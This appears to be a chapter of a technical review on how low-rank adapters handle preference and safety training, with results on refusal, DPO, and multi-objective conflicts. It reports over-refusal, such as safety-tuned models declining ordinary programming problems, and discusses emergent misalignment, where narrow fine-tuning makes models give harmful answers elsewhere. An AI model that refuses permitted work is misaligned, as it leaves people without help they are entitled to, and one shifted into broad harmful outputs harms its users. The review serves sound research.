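IA³ scored 22.3% after training, and too few parameters cannot be the only reason. Its scaling factors start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged, so an adapter that learned nothing would have scored 40.5%.

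## Training a single preference or safety objective with a small adapter

Unlike most of the tasks so far, preference and safety objectives rarely have a result that a program can check, such as a correct number or a memorised token. A developer who wants a helpful or harmless model has to train it on human judgements, a reward model's scores or written examples of good behaviour. A small adapter should seldom run out of storage, since a judgement of which of two answers is better carries at most one bit. But it could still lack the directions it needs to change the model's behaviour in the right way.

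### Learning from a reward model

An early test came from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They took an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B model and a reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public research platform, and ran PPO on 20,000 instructions. Their rank-8 adapters covered only the attention matrices. A pool of language models then compared the answers to 805 test instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. For a separate test of accuracy, each model wrote biographies of 183 people:

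| Model | Win rate (%) | Facts per biography | Share of facts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 37.0 | 19.3 | 39.7 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | 46.7 | 37.1 | 34.5 |
| PPO, rank 8 | 47.5 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| PPO, rank 8, no drift penalty | 48.2 | 33.9 | 38.4 |

The adapter matched full fine-tuning on win rate and seemed to do slightly less damage to accuracy. The fully fine-tuned model wrote the longest biographies, and multiplying the columns gives it roughly 13 correct and 24 false facts per biography, compared with 13 correct and 21 false for the adapter without a drift penalty.

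Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps the model close to its starting point, which would explain why PPO worked without the usual penalty. They could not test this because they lacked the hardware to run full fine-tuning without the penalty. Their full fine-tuning result comes from a checkpoint released by AlpacaFarm, which was trained for fewer than half as many steps as the LoRA model. The experiment therefore shows that a rank-8 adapter could reach a published result, which may not be the best that full fine-tuning can do. Lowering the scaling factor α from 64 to 1 reduced performance by about 6 points, more than half of the gain from PPO.

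Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) tested more tasks and several ranks in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, again with adapters on the attention matrices only. When they trained reward models from PaLM 2 S, the largest text model they used, adapters of rank 1 to 16 came within 2.5 points of full fine-tuning's accuracy on all four datasets, and higher rank gave no consistent benefit. They tuned the learning rate for both methods on most of these datasets. On harmlessness data, the best rate for LoRA was 20 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

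They then used reinforcement learning to train models that write answers or operate apps. A larger model, PaLM 2 L, judged the results. These are the scores in percent for PaLM 2 S, where "wins" are answers that the judge preferred to those of a fixed comparison model:

| | Harmless answers | Helpfulness wins | Summary wins | Correct app actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
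| Rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 77.7 |
| Rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 81.6 |

The paper states in its text that higher ranks produced better models, but in a table caption that rank made no significant difference. The effect of rank seems to depend on the objective. Rank 1 was enough for harmlessness, but it achieved about 60% of full fine-tuning's gain in helpfulness and no gain in app control. Harmlessness is also the easiest of these scores to raise, because the judge only answers yes or no and a refusal counts as harmless. Every setting scored above 96%, so the test could hardly have shown an advantage for a larger adapter.

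Results on the smaller models were more erratic. On the smallest, the win rate in summary comparisons rose from 16.0% after SFT to 31.7% with a rank-16 adapter and 48.4% with full fine-tuning. The adapter achieved only about half the gain of full fine-tuning, although Sidahmed and colleagues describe LoRA as falling marginally short at this size. On the middle-sized model, LoRA led full fine-tuning by 17 points on app control. Full fine-tuning can make any change that an adapter can, so a lead that large suggests the fully fine-tuned model was poorly trained. Sidahmed and colleagues do not report separate learning-rate searches for the two methods in this stage.

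### Teaching a reasoning model to refuse

Safety training often harms other abilities, which a harmlessness score does not measure. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied three models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. This kind of reasoning training makes models less safe. Further training on refusals restores safety but tends to lower reasoning scores, a loss known as the "safety tax".

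The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful requests, each paired with a short thought that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. They either trained all the weights for five passes through the data or trained rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices for ten. After each pass, they tested the model on 310 harmful requests and on problems in mathematics, science and programming. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at reasoning. The adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops for the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and for the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME.

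On the largest model, the researchers then looked for the smallest adapter that still worked well. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and AIME scores and nearly the best on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP block, worked as well as adapting all three and better on the two programming tests. Adapters on layers 17 to 32 did nearly as well as adapters on all 48 layers, while those on layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did worse. A rank-1 adapter on 16 up-projections has about 300,000 parameters, or one for every 50,000 weights in the model.

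To explain the loss of reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of the updates from full fine-tuning. Stable rank is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. A matrix with singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 111/100, or 1.11, while one with four equal singular values has a stable rank of 4. In most layers, the update's stable rank was between 40 and 100. They conjecture that refusal needs only a few directions and that the other directions in the update disturb weights that reasoning depends on.

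The fully fine-tuned models' low scores may reflect excessive refusal as well as damaged reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, these models often refused to answer programming problems unless the test software began the answer for them. Both methods also used a learning rate of 0.00005, although LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have taught the models to refuse with fewer side effects. The rank-1 result holds despite this weak baseline, because the adapted models kept most of the original models' reasoning scores.

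### How surplus rank could erase an old ability

The same paper analyses forgetting in a linear model whose old and new tasks depend on separate sets of inputs. Training starts from the best weights for the old task and uses only data from the new one, in which the old task's inputs appear as faint noise. Ignoring this noise lowers the loss slightly, so full fine-tuning, run to convergence, sets the weights on those inputs to zero.

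A rank-r adapter behaves differently. Suppose the new task needs r* directions and r is at least that large. The adapter spends r* directions on the new task and uses any others to cancel the strongest parts of the old weights. Apart from a small error due to noise, the share of the old task lost is at most

(r − r*) / (stable rank of the old weights).

If the new task needs one direction and the old weights have a stable rank of 100, a rank-9 adapter loses at most 8% of the old task. If the stable rank is 10, the same adapter could lose 80%. A rank-1 adapter loses almost nothing in either case. On this account, refusal training works well with LoRA because refusal needs few directions and reasoning uses many.

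The result makes full fine-tuning look worse than it has to be, because it assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling. If the new task's inputs have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.25, each step of gradient descent halves the remaining error in the new weights and shrinks the old weights by 0.5%. After ten steps, full fine-tuning has removed 99.9% of the error in the new weights, and the old weights are still at 95% of their original size. Stopping early therefore protects the old task in this model too.

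Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested their theory on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without special training in reasoning, and found that LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off between refusing harmful requests and performing ordinary language tasks. They argue that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and probably has a lower stable rank. But they did not measure this, and the model's size, training history and tests all changed at once. If they used rank 1, as in most of their experiments, the formula predicts hardly any loss, because a rank-1 adapter has no spare directions.

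### One direction for refusal

The idea that refusal needs few directions comes from research on activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text. Earlier studies cited by Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a single direction in these vectors can control whether a model refuses. Adding a vector along that direction makes refusal more likely.

A rank-1 adapter can do something similar, but only for some inputs. It consists of a column b and a row a, and it adds (a·x)b to the output for an input x. Suppose a·x is 5 for a typical harmful request and 0.1 for a harmless one, and b points in the direction of refusal. The adapter then pushes the model 50 times as hard towards refusal for the harmful request as for the harmless one. For this to work, the frozen model must already represent harmful and harmless requests differently, and its later layers must already turn b into a refusal.

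The refusal directions in the earlier studies were most prominent in the middle layers, where the adapters also worked best. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it. A more direct test would compare the trained columns b with a refusal direction measured in the same model. "Rank 1" describes the update to each matrix, so rank-1 adapters on three matrices in each of 48 layers make 144 separate updates, and even the version with 16 up-projections makes 16. These adapters could therefore succeed by changing behaviour along many directions.

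### Where to place the adapter for DPO

The middle layers also did well in a study of preference optimisation. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025, revised 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They put all their adapters on attention matrices. One version had rank 16 in the middle third of the layers, and another spread the same number of parameters over every layer, at rank 5 or 6. A third had rank 16 in every layer and about three times as many parameters.

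The researchers also tried other blocks of neighbouring layers and selected one near the middle based on its loss on separate data. This block was the middle third for Qwen and layers 9 to 19 for Llama. The table gives differences with 95% intervals. A negative loss difference or a positive judge score favours the middle layers. The judge score is the percentage of prompts the adapter won minus the percentage it lost, as judged by DeepSeek-v4-pro.

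| Comparison | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, middle third against equal parameters in all layers | −0.0086 (−0.0095 to −0.0078) | −0.0057 (−0.0109 to −0.0006) |
| Loss, selected block against rank 16 in all layers | +0.0028 (−0.0010 to +0.0066) | +0.0036 (−0.0024 to +0.0096) |
| Judge, middle third against equal parameters in all layers | +8.1 (+3.5 to +12.6) | −7.6 (−12.4 to −3.0) |
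| Judge, selected block against rank 16 in all layers | −4.3 (−8.7 to +0.2) | −6.1 (−11.0 to −1.3) |

At equal size, the middle-layer adapter had the lower loss on both models. Both the differences and the total improvement were small. DPO starts with a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, because the model being trained is initially identical to the starting model. The best block in Qwen reached an average of 0.675, so a difference of 0.0086 is about half of the total improvement. The small improvement also suggests that the runs stopped early in learning. All used the same low learning rate of 0.00001 for a single pass. The middle layers may just learn faster, and longer training or a higher learning rate might close the gap.

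It remained unclear whether the selected block is as good as rank 16 in all layers, since both loss intervals include zero. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, adapting all layers gave a clearly lower loss than adapting only the middle third, by 0.0072 (0.0035 to 0.0109).

A lower loss did not always mean better answers. At equal size on Llama, the judge preferred the adapter with the higher loss, and a second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed. The researchers themselves also compared answers from the selected block with those from rank 16 in all layers, without knowing which adapter had produced which answer. Their votes leaned towards all layers on both models, but the intervals again included zero. They judged Chinese translations of the English answers, for only 120 prompts per model.

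Removing parts of a trained adapter gave equally mixed results. In the Llama model with adapters in every layer, removing those in the middle third raised the loss but had no clear effect on answer quality, while removing those in the first third lowered the quality score by 0.46 on a five-point scale. Using only the middle layers had a clearer benefit for memory and training time. With the same number of parameters, adapters confined to the middle third used about 18 GiB less peak memory and took about 19% less time per training step. Chen, Dong and Zhang did not include full fine-tuning, so their study doesn't show how much any of these adapters lost by being small.

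### Broad changes from narrow training

Narrow training on harmful material can lead a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that even a rank-1 adapter can cause this.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three models with narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts from outside these fields, with eight answers to each, between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. In a second test, fine-tuning had made the bad answer more likely relative to the good one on nine of ten held-out pairs for each model, although most of the answers each model wrote were not misaligned. So a shift in preference between given answers can be much more consistent than the change in what a model writes. The same caution applies to DPO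 loss, which also compares given answers.

The extent of a change in a model's behaviour is thus a poor guide to the rank the change requires. A shift in a single direction can affect behaviour on thousands of topics if it strengthens a general tendency the model already has. But values that depend on context require the model to behave differently in cases that look alike, and a broad shift may blur those distinctions.

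### Drawing on abilities the model already has

The refusal results could mean that safety is a simple objective, or that the model had already learned the difficult part. To refuse a harmful request, it has to understand the request, recognise the danger and write a polite reply. Pretraining and earlier safety training could have taught it all of this, so the adapter may only have had to make an existing response more likely. The same may be true of a preferred style or length, which accounts for some of what judges reward. In Sun and colleagues' PPO experiments, answers grew longer as win rates rose.

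This explanation fits the earlier finding in *Bits That Count* that bringing out an existing ability takes far less information than teaching a new one. Reasoning models that had become less safe than their predecessors probably also had a dormant ability to refuse. But an existing ability doesn't guarantee that LoRA will work. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct could presumably refuse some requests before its extra training, and LoRA still failed to make it safer without unacceptable tradeoffs.

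Researchers could separate the two explanations by teaching a model rules it cannot have seen before, such as an invented company's policy that its assistant may discuss some products only with certain customers, with no familiar pattern to the restrictions. If a rank-1 adapter could learn ordinary refusals but not these rules, given the same amount of data and careful tuning, its success with refusals would depend heavily on pretraining. The experiment should also test the model with the rules written in the prompt, to check that it can follow them at all.

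### Testing values that depend on context

Refusal tests consist mostly of requests that any cautious model should refuse, so a crude rule can score well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's tests included neither jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, nor harmless requests that sound dangerous. Alderete and colleagues' safety classifiers scored well on their main test but often failed on harmless requests of this kind.

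A better test would use pairs of conversations in which the request is the same but the context changes the right answer. Someone who asks how to open a locked door should get help if they say they have lost the key to their own flat, but a refusal if they say the flat belongs to a former partner who won't let them in. A pair should count as correct only if the model handles both conversations well, because a model that always refuses would get half of the individual conversations right. The test should also include kinds of context that are absent from the training data, since a model could otherwise learn to react to phrases such as "former partner" without weighing the situation.

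When researchers compare a small adapter with full fine-tuning, they should give each method its own learning-rate search, the same data and several random seeds. They should also decide beforehand how small a difference they will treat as no difference. Detecting small differences takes many examples. If two models each get 80% of the preference pairs right and make their errors independently, it takes about 2,200 pairs to narrow the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy to ±2 percentage points. The human comparison in the DPO study used 120 prompts per model.

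Researchers could vary the number of distinctions the model has to learn, for example from 5 to 500, while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. If the smallest rank that matches full fine-tuning rises with the number of distinctions, and neither longer training nor a different learning rate removes the effect, limited capacity is a likely cause. If full fine-tuning fails as well, the cause is more likely the data, the training method or the model's understanding of the situations.

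## What happens when several objectives share one adapter

Rank-1 adapters were enough to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, but those adapters only had to learn refusal. If one adapter trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness does worse than two trained separately, it may be too small for both goals, or the goals may require incompatible behaviour. Training may also have failed to find adapter weights that would have served both. In all three cases, a gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other.

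### Too little rank or incompatible goals

A single weight matrix is enough to illustrate the difference. Suppose objective 1 needs the update to turn the input v₁ into the output 3u₁, and objective 2 needs it to turn v₂ into u₂. All four vectors have length 1, u₁ is perpendicular to u₂, and v₁ is perpendicular to v₂. The error on each objective is the squared distance between the actual output and the one it needs. This update meets both objectives:

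ΔW = 3u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ

It has rank 2. By the approximation theorem, the closest rank-1 matrix is 3u₁v₁ᵀ, which serves objective 1 perfectly and does nothing for objective 2:

```
 serves both          closest rank-1
 objectives           matrix

   3   0                3   0
   0   1                0   0
```

A rank-1 update can also trade off one error against the other by pointing its output between u₁ and u₂. At an angle θ from u₁, the lowest possible errors are E₁ = 9 sin²θ and E₂ = cos²θ, so E₁/9 + E₂ = 1. At 45 degrees, the errors are 4.5 and 0.5. These trade-offs form a Pareto front, and a researcher who saw only rank-1 results would probably conclude that the objectives conflict, even though a rank-2 update can reduce both errors to zero.

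If both objectives need the output to move along u₁, the joint update is 3u₁v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ = u₁(3v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, and rank 1 suffices. If objective 1 needs the output u for some input and objective 2 needs −u for the same input, the output can only be a compromise. An output of tu gives an error of (1 − t)² on objective 1 and (1 + t)² on objective 2, whatever the rank.

| What the objectives need | Lowest errors (E₁, E₂) at rank 1 | At higher rank |
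|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular outputs for perpendicular inputs | (0, 1), (4.5, 0.5) or (9, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The same output direction for perpendicular inputs | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Opposite outputs for the same input | (0, 4), (1, 1) or (4, 0) | No better |

Two inputs that need different outputs can also be nearly the same, such as two requests to open a locked door that differ only in who lives there. Suppose their unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the update must map one to u and the other to −u. The rank-1 update ubᵀ can do this, but b must have a length of at least 10, compared with 1 if the update had to handle only one of the inputs. A short run or strong weight decay may not produce an update that large, and a higher rank would not reduce the size needed.

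A real model has hundreds of adapted matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 if every attention and MLP matrix gets an adapter, so even at rank 1, some layers could serve one objective and some the other. The example therefore can't predict what rank would be too low for a real model to learn both objectives.

### Conflicting gradients

In *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that low rank also causes problems during training. Two objectives conflict when their gradients have negative cosine similarity, so a small gradient step that improves one harms the other. Yang and colleagues expect such conflicts to be more frequent and more severe in a low-rank adapter than in full fine-tuning, which has many more directions in which to avoid them. They did not measure how often conflicts occur.

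A short calculation supports the "more severe" half of the claim. Take one training example per objective, with inputs x₁ and x₂ to a layer, and let e₁ and e₂ be the gradients with respect to the layer's output. The cosine similarity between the two objectives' gradients is

- cos(e₁, e₂) · cos(x₁, x₂) for the full matrix, and
- cos(e₁, e₂) · cos(Ax₁, Ax₂) for the adapter's matrix B.

When two inputs are perpendicular, their gradients for the full matrix do not interfere. But a rank-1 adapter reduces each input to a single number, so cos(Ax₁, Ax₂) is either 1 or −1. With random starting values in A, the cosine's typical size is 1/√r, which is 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 64. Low rank can therefore create strong interference between unrelated examples. It doesn't necessarily make conflicts more frequent, since the cosine between two random vectors is negative half the time in any number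 of dimensions.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Ortho-LoRA, adapts an earlier method for training whole models. It computes a gradient for each task, and when gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it replaces gᵢ by

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / |gⱼ|²) gⱼ,

which is perpendicular to gⱼ. (In one place the paper divides by |gᵢ|² instead, probably a misprint.) Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), so an ordinary joint step improves task 2 and leaves task 1 where it was. Projecting each gradient against the other's original value gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A step based on their sum, (0.5, 1.5), improves both tasks. Ortho-LoRA makes this correction separately for A and B, because two tasks may need the same features of the input but different outputs.

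They tested it on RoBERTa-base, with adapters on the query and value matrices and three classification tasks: MultiNLI, QQP and the sentiment of movie reviews. Separate rank-8 adapters for the three tasks averaged 89.9. These are the averages for a single shared adapter:

| Rank | Ordinary joint training | Ortho-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.8 | 89.1 |
| 8 | 88.4 | 89.6 |
| 16 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| 32 | 89.2 | 89.9 |

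Although higher rank helped joint training, at least 1.2 of the 1.5 points that ordinary joint training lost at rank 8 came from optimisation rather than limited capacity. Ortho-LoRA changes only how the adapter trains, and it averaged 89.6 at rank 8, so a rank-8 adapter can reach that score on these tasks. Under ordinary joint training, the rank-32 adapter still scored 0.7 points below the three separate adapters, even though it has a third more parameters than all three combined.

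Yang and colleagues claim in their abstract that Ortho-LoRA recovers 95% of the gap between joint and separate training, but the scores at rank 8 show a recovery of 1.2 out of 1.5 points, or 80%. They used one learning rate and did not compare with full fine-tuning, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap without projection. The study can't show what happens when goals are incompatible, because its three tasks come from different datasets and never require opposite answers to the same question.

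### Measured gradients in preference training

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference objective, then continued training it on another. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with that of the earlier objective. The average cosine similarity was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, and they conclude that opposed gradients are probably not the main cause of forgetting.

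Noise could hide a real conflict in this measurement, because each gradient comes from a limited batch of examples. If the random part of each gradient is ten times as long as the part that reflects the objective, even exactly opposite objectives give a cosine of only about −0.01. The cosine between gradients from two batches of the same objective would show how much noise there is. If it is also near zero, the measurement can't detect conflict.

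Bhandari and colleagues also found that the second stage moved the adapter's parameters at nearly a right angle to their values after the first stage. This is weak evidence, because those values probably came mostly from the random initialisation and only slightly from what the adapter learned in the first stage. In every run, the parameter vector had a length of about 49 after the first stage, almost the same as its expected length before training. By default, the software library they used fills each matrix A with random numbers whose squares add up to about r/3, so at rank 32, 224 such matrices start with a combined length of about √(224 × 32/3), or 48.9.

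### Training on one preference after another

The behavioural results of the same study are more informative. The table shows the percentage of held-out answer pairs on which training shifted the model, relative to the original, towards the preferred answer. A score of 50% means no net shift. Arrows show the change during the second stage.

| Dataset | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
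| HH-RLHF | Harmless: 67.0 → 61.4 | Helpful: 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful: 66.1 → 55.4 | Harmless: 41.1 → 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbose: 86.1 → 80.1 | Coherent: 51.2 → 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherent: 66.0 → 57.0 | Verbose: 45.3 → 83.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless: 95.6 → 95.9 | Helpful: 51.4 → 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful: 67.3 → 57.4 | Harmless: 73.5 → 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Follows instructions: 85.1 → 87.8 | Honest: 84.3 → 86.0 |
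| UltraFeedback | Honest: 82.4 → 84.1 | Follows instructions: 85.8 → 87.9 |

On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, training for either helpfulness or harmlessness alone moved the model the wrong way on most pairs for the other objective. On UltraFeedback, training for instruction-following improved honesty slightly more than training for honesty did (84.3% against 82.4%), so the two sets of labels probably reward much the same answers. The adapter was the same size throughout, so the differences between datasets must come from the objectives and their data.

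Limited storage in the adapter probably didn't cause the forgetting. Each objective had at most 9,000 training pairs, so the two together supplied at most 18,000 bits of judgements, while the adapter had 84 million parameters. A more likely cause is that the second stage included no data for the first objective, so nothing in that stage trained the model to keep what it had learned. Training on both objectives together might have preserved more. Bhandari and colleagues tested only one rank and one random seed, so their results can't show whether a larger adapter would forget less.

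In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) varied the adapter's rank and compared sequential with joint training. He trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose. An agent that guessed the dose scored 3 out of 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while one that asked for it scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Agents that use the tools to find a safe course of action and then take it typically score 3 on both.

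Plaut built DPO pairs from the attempts of 27 models. For joint training, he preferred attempts with a higher average of the two scores. These are the average scores at rank 16 with a DPO constant β of 0.05, calculated from his results for all four models and both judges:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
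| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |
| GPT-5.1, for comparison | 2.54 | 2.35 |

Across all the trained models, gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness. A straight line explained 77% of the variation at rank 16 and 75% at rank 64. Joint training produced another point on the same line. GPT-5.1's results show that the two goals are compatible on these tasks, but increasing the rank fourfold did not help the smaller models reach both.

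Something other than rank seems more likely to have been the limit. The joint datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 pairs, while the single-objective datasets had 10,000 to 13,400. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is low for LoRA. Smaller models may also be unable to find solutions like those of GPT-5.1. Plaut could not fit full fine-tuning into memory, so the experiments don't show what these models could achieve without an adapter.

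He also found that 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training at rank 16. At rank 64, the figure was 80% or 92%, depending on β. However, helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness essentially unchanged, at 2.22 before training and 2.21 after. Plaut says he has not ruled out that safety may have survived because the second stage was weak. His sequential runs also gave each objective its own adapter, since he merged the first into the model before training the second. Two rank-16 adapters trained this way can make a combined update of rank 32, but the results fell on the same line as those of a single joint adapter.

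### Reserving directions for each objective

If two objectives interfere because their updates use the same directions, confining the updates to different directions should help. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains an adapter for one preference, such as harmlessness, and takes the singular value decomposition of its update. The method then restricts training on the next preference to output directions that the first update hardly uses. To decide how many directions to make available, it enlarges their singular values and measures how much the model's reward on safety data falls. By default, at least two-thirds of the reward must remain.

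They tested this on fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B with rank-16 adapters. Harmlessness is the share of harmless responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness is a win rate. These are the percentages for Llama 3, trained on SafeRLHF for harmlessness and UltraFeedback for helpfulness:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None of these preferences | 46.7 | 50.0 |
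| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5 | 77.2 |
| DPO, both | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| OrthAlign, both | 88.1 | 69.9 |

OrthAlign scored within 2.3 points of the model trained only for harmlessness and within 7.3 points of the one trained only for helpfulness. It scored 22 points higher in harmlessness and about 2 points lower in helpfulness than ordinary DPO trained on both objectives. When truthfulness was added as a third objective and the later preferences came from HelpSteer2, OrthAlign averaged 76.0% across the three tests, compared with 63.8% for ordinary DPO. The harmlessness score doesn't measure excessive refusal, because AdvBench contains no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

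Lin and colleagues kept the adapter's rank fixed and varied the number of directions available to the second objective, helpfulness. Increasing it from 12 to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%. With 14 or more directions, helpfulness stayed between 63.6% and 65.8%. Helpfulness training evidently had enough directions at 14, and adding more only allowed it to reduce harmlessness. This is some of the most direct evidence that the adapter had enough rank for these two objectives.

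The paper's theory is less convincing than its measurements. Its main theorem is meant to limit how much later training can harm safety, but as printed it puts an upper limit on the change in a safety score where higher is better, so it limits how much safety can improve. Requiring perpendicular updates could also be a handicap when objectives are compatible. In the matrix example where both goals share an output direction, this method would prevent the second goal's update from using that direction.

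### Pairs with opposite labels

Some preference data contains a conflict that no training method can remove. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write summaries of Reddit posts that are both good and short. Each of the 92,858 examples has two summaries, with one label for the better summary and another for the shorter. In 60% of the examples, the two labels are on different summaries.

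On those examples, the two DPO losses pull in exactly opposite directions. Let h be the difference in m (the log-probability ratio used in DPO) between the better summary and the shorter one. With weight w on quality, the joint loss is

−w log σ(βh) − (1 − w) log σ(−βh).

The loss is lowest when σ(βh) = w. At w = 0.8, it can't fall below 0.50, whatever the model's size. At equal weights (w = 0.5), the best value of h is zero, where training starts, so the model learns nothing from these examples.

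The labels also limit the final scores. For each objective, Chen and colleagues convert the difference between the model's log-probabilities for the two summaries into a number between 0 and 1, then average it over held-out examples. The numbers for quality and conciseness add up to 1 when the labels disagree and can approach 2 when they agree. If 60% of the held-out examples also have opposite labels, the two averages can add up to at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, whether the model is trained with a rank-1 adapter or full fine-tuning.

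Any simultaneous improvement must come from the examples on which the labels agree, and a poor training method can fail to achieve it. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, starts from the weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, g₀ = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂. It then adds a correction that favours the objective that would otherwise improve least. The correction's length is a fixed fraction of g₀'s, and its direction comes from a mixture of the gradients. RACO caps each gradient's share of this mixture at the weight the user gave that objective. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 0.2 before rescaling, so the less important objective can't dominate the correction.

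On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, RACO achieved better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than a plain weighted sum at each of five preference vectors. With unequal weights, the weighted sum usually improved the more heavily weighted objective at the other's expense, while RACO improved both. For helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 as the judge preferred RACO's answers in most comparisons, but RACO's win rate was as low as 43% in one.

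Chen and colleagues prove that RACO, when it uses the full-dataset gradient, approaches points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. RACO doesn't change what counts as a solution, so its advantage must come from the path training takes. Their ablations vary the cap and the size of the correction, so they don't test whether a larger adapter would have the same effect.

### How many bits several rewards add

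Storage capacity is also unlikely to be the problem in reinforcement learning with several objectives. This is an inference from Thinking Machines Lab's argument that one right-or-wrong reward provides at most 1 bit per episode, and none of the five studies above tested it.

Suppose each answer receives k right-or-wrong rewards. If the training method uses them separately, as Ortho-LoRA or RACO would, the update can depend on all k values, and their joint entropy is at most k bits. If the method first adds them up with equal weights, the total can take only k + 1 values, so it provides at most log₂(k + 1) bits:

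| Rewards per answer | Used separately | Added with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 4 | 4 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 8 | 8 bits | 3.17 bits |

Unequal weights can preserve the full k bits. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the four combinations of two binary rewards give four different totals (0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1). Correlated rewards provide fewer bits. If helpfulness and harmlessness were always opposite, the second reward would add no information, so two completely conflicting objectives take no more storage than one.

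The number of bits therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of objectives. With ten such rewards per answer, Thinking Machines Lab's run on MATH would have supplied at most 3.2 million bits, less than the roughly 5 million that a rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B can hold at 2 bits per parameter. As with a single reward, this count leaves out details of the sampled answers that the adapter may also store, and it doesn't show how many directions the objectives need.

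### An experiment to separate capacity from conflict

Each of these studies covers only part of the comparison needed to tell the causes apart. For k objectives, a fuller experiment would train:

1. a separate adapter of rank r for each objective;
2. a joint adapter of rank r;
3. a joint adapter of rank kr;
4. all the model's weights, on the same joint data.

The k separate adapters, each of rank r, show how well the model can do on each objective alone. A joint adapter of rank kr has as many parameters as the separate ones combined and can represent the sum of their updates. Researchers would train each joint version with several preference vectors, for example five from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.1), and plot the resulting Pareto fronts. A single preference vector could be misleading, because two methods may reach different points on the same front. Every version needs its own learning-rate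 search.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Rank r falls short, and rank kr matches full fine-tuning | Too little capacity at rank r |
| Both ranks fall short of full fine-tuning by about the same amount | Poor optimisation of the adapters |
| All joint versions share a front that falls short of the separate adapters | Conflict between objectives, or a limit of the data or model |
| Rank r matches full fine-tuning and the separate adapters | No problem to explain |

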